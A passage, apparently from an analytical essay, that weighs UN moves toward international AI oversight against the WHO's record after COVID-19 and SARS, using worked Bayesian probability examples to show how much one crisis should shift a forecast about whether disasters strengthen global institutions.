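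Guterres went further at the Barbados summit on 23 November, when he asked that the framework he wanted within a year include independent and credible oversight. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for a larger UN conference in May 2027. By early December none of these steps had given an international body the right to inspect an AI company, collect money from governments or issue binding rules.

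This is only weak support for the sceptical reading of COVID-19. Supporters of the crisis argument never claimed that an incident without mass casualties would be enough. Five months is also a short time for states to respond, although it was long enough after Chernobyl. It is hard to say which of these steps the incidents caused, because the Security Council had been holding meetings on AI since 2023 and the UN had planned its conferences separately.

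### How much one case should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, shows roughly how much COVID-19 should change someone's view. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that large disasters strengthen central international bodies. They judge that the WHO's actual record had a 30 per cent chance of occurring if this is true and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. The probability of seeing this record is then 0.18 (0.6 × 0.3) from the case where they are right plus 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8) from the case where they are wrong, or 0.50 in total. Their confidence falls to 0.18 divided by 0.50, which is 36 per cent.

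Because AI differs from disease in so many ways, that person might give the pandemic only half as much weight. Their 60 per cent confidence is equivalent to odds of 1.5 to 1. At full weight, the evidence would multiply these odds by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Half weight means multiplying by the square root of that number, about 0.61, instead. On these figures, the odds become 0.92 to 1, so the person's confidence falls to about 48 per cent, from moderately confident to unsure.

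The inputs are illustrative, and reasonable people would choose others. A reader impressed by the new treaty, the amended regulations and the higher dues might give the record a 60 per cent chance if disasters do strengthen central bodies and a 40 per cent chance if they don't. Confidence that they do would then rise from 60 to 69 per cent. Much of the disagreement about COVID-19 is about whether to measure centralization by new rules or by new authority.

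Other crises should also count as evidence. If the stronger regulations after SARS were 70 per cent likely assuming the belief is true and 40 per cent likely otherwise, adding them to the full-weight calculation would raise confidence back from 36 to about 50 per cent. Someone who looks only at COVID-19 will be too pessimistic. But people remember the disasters that produced institutions better than those that did not, so someone who looks only at famous successes will be too hopeful.

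COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected, and most governments kept working throughout. An AI catastrophe that killed far more people in a few days, or that leaders saw as a threat to their own survival, might lead governments to make concessions that no pandemic has produced. It might also leave them too weak or too hostile to negotiate. SARS and COVID-19 provide little evidence about events on that scale.

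The WHO's loss of money and members depended heavily on the 2024 American election, which could have gone the other way. The election does not explain why the WHO lacks the power to inspect outbreaks uninvited or issue binding orders. The pandemic is therefore better evidence about whether governments would give an AI agency such powers than about whether they would join or fund one.
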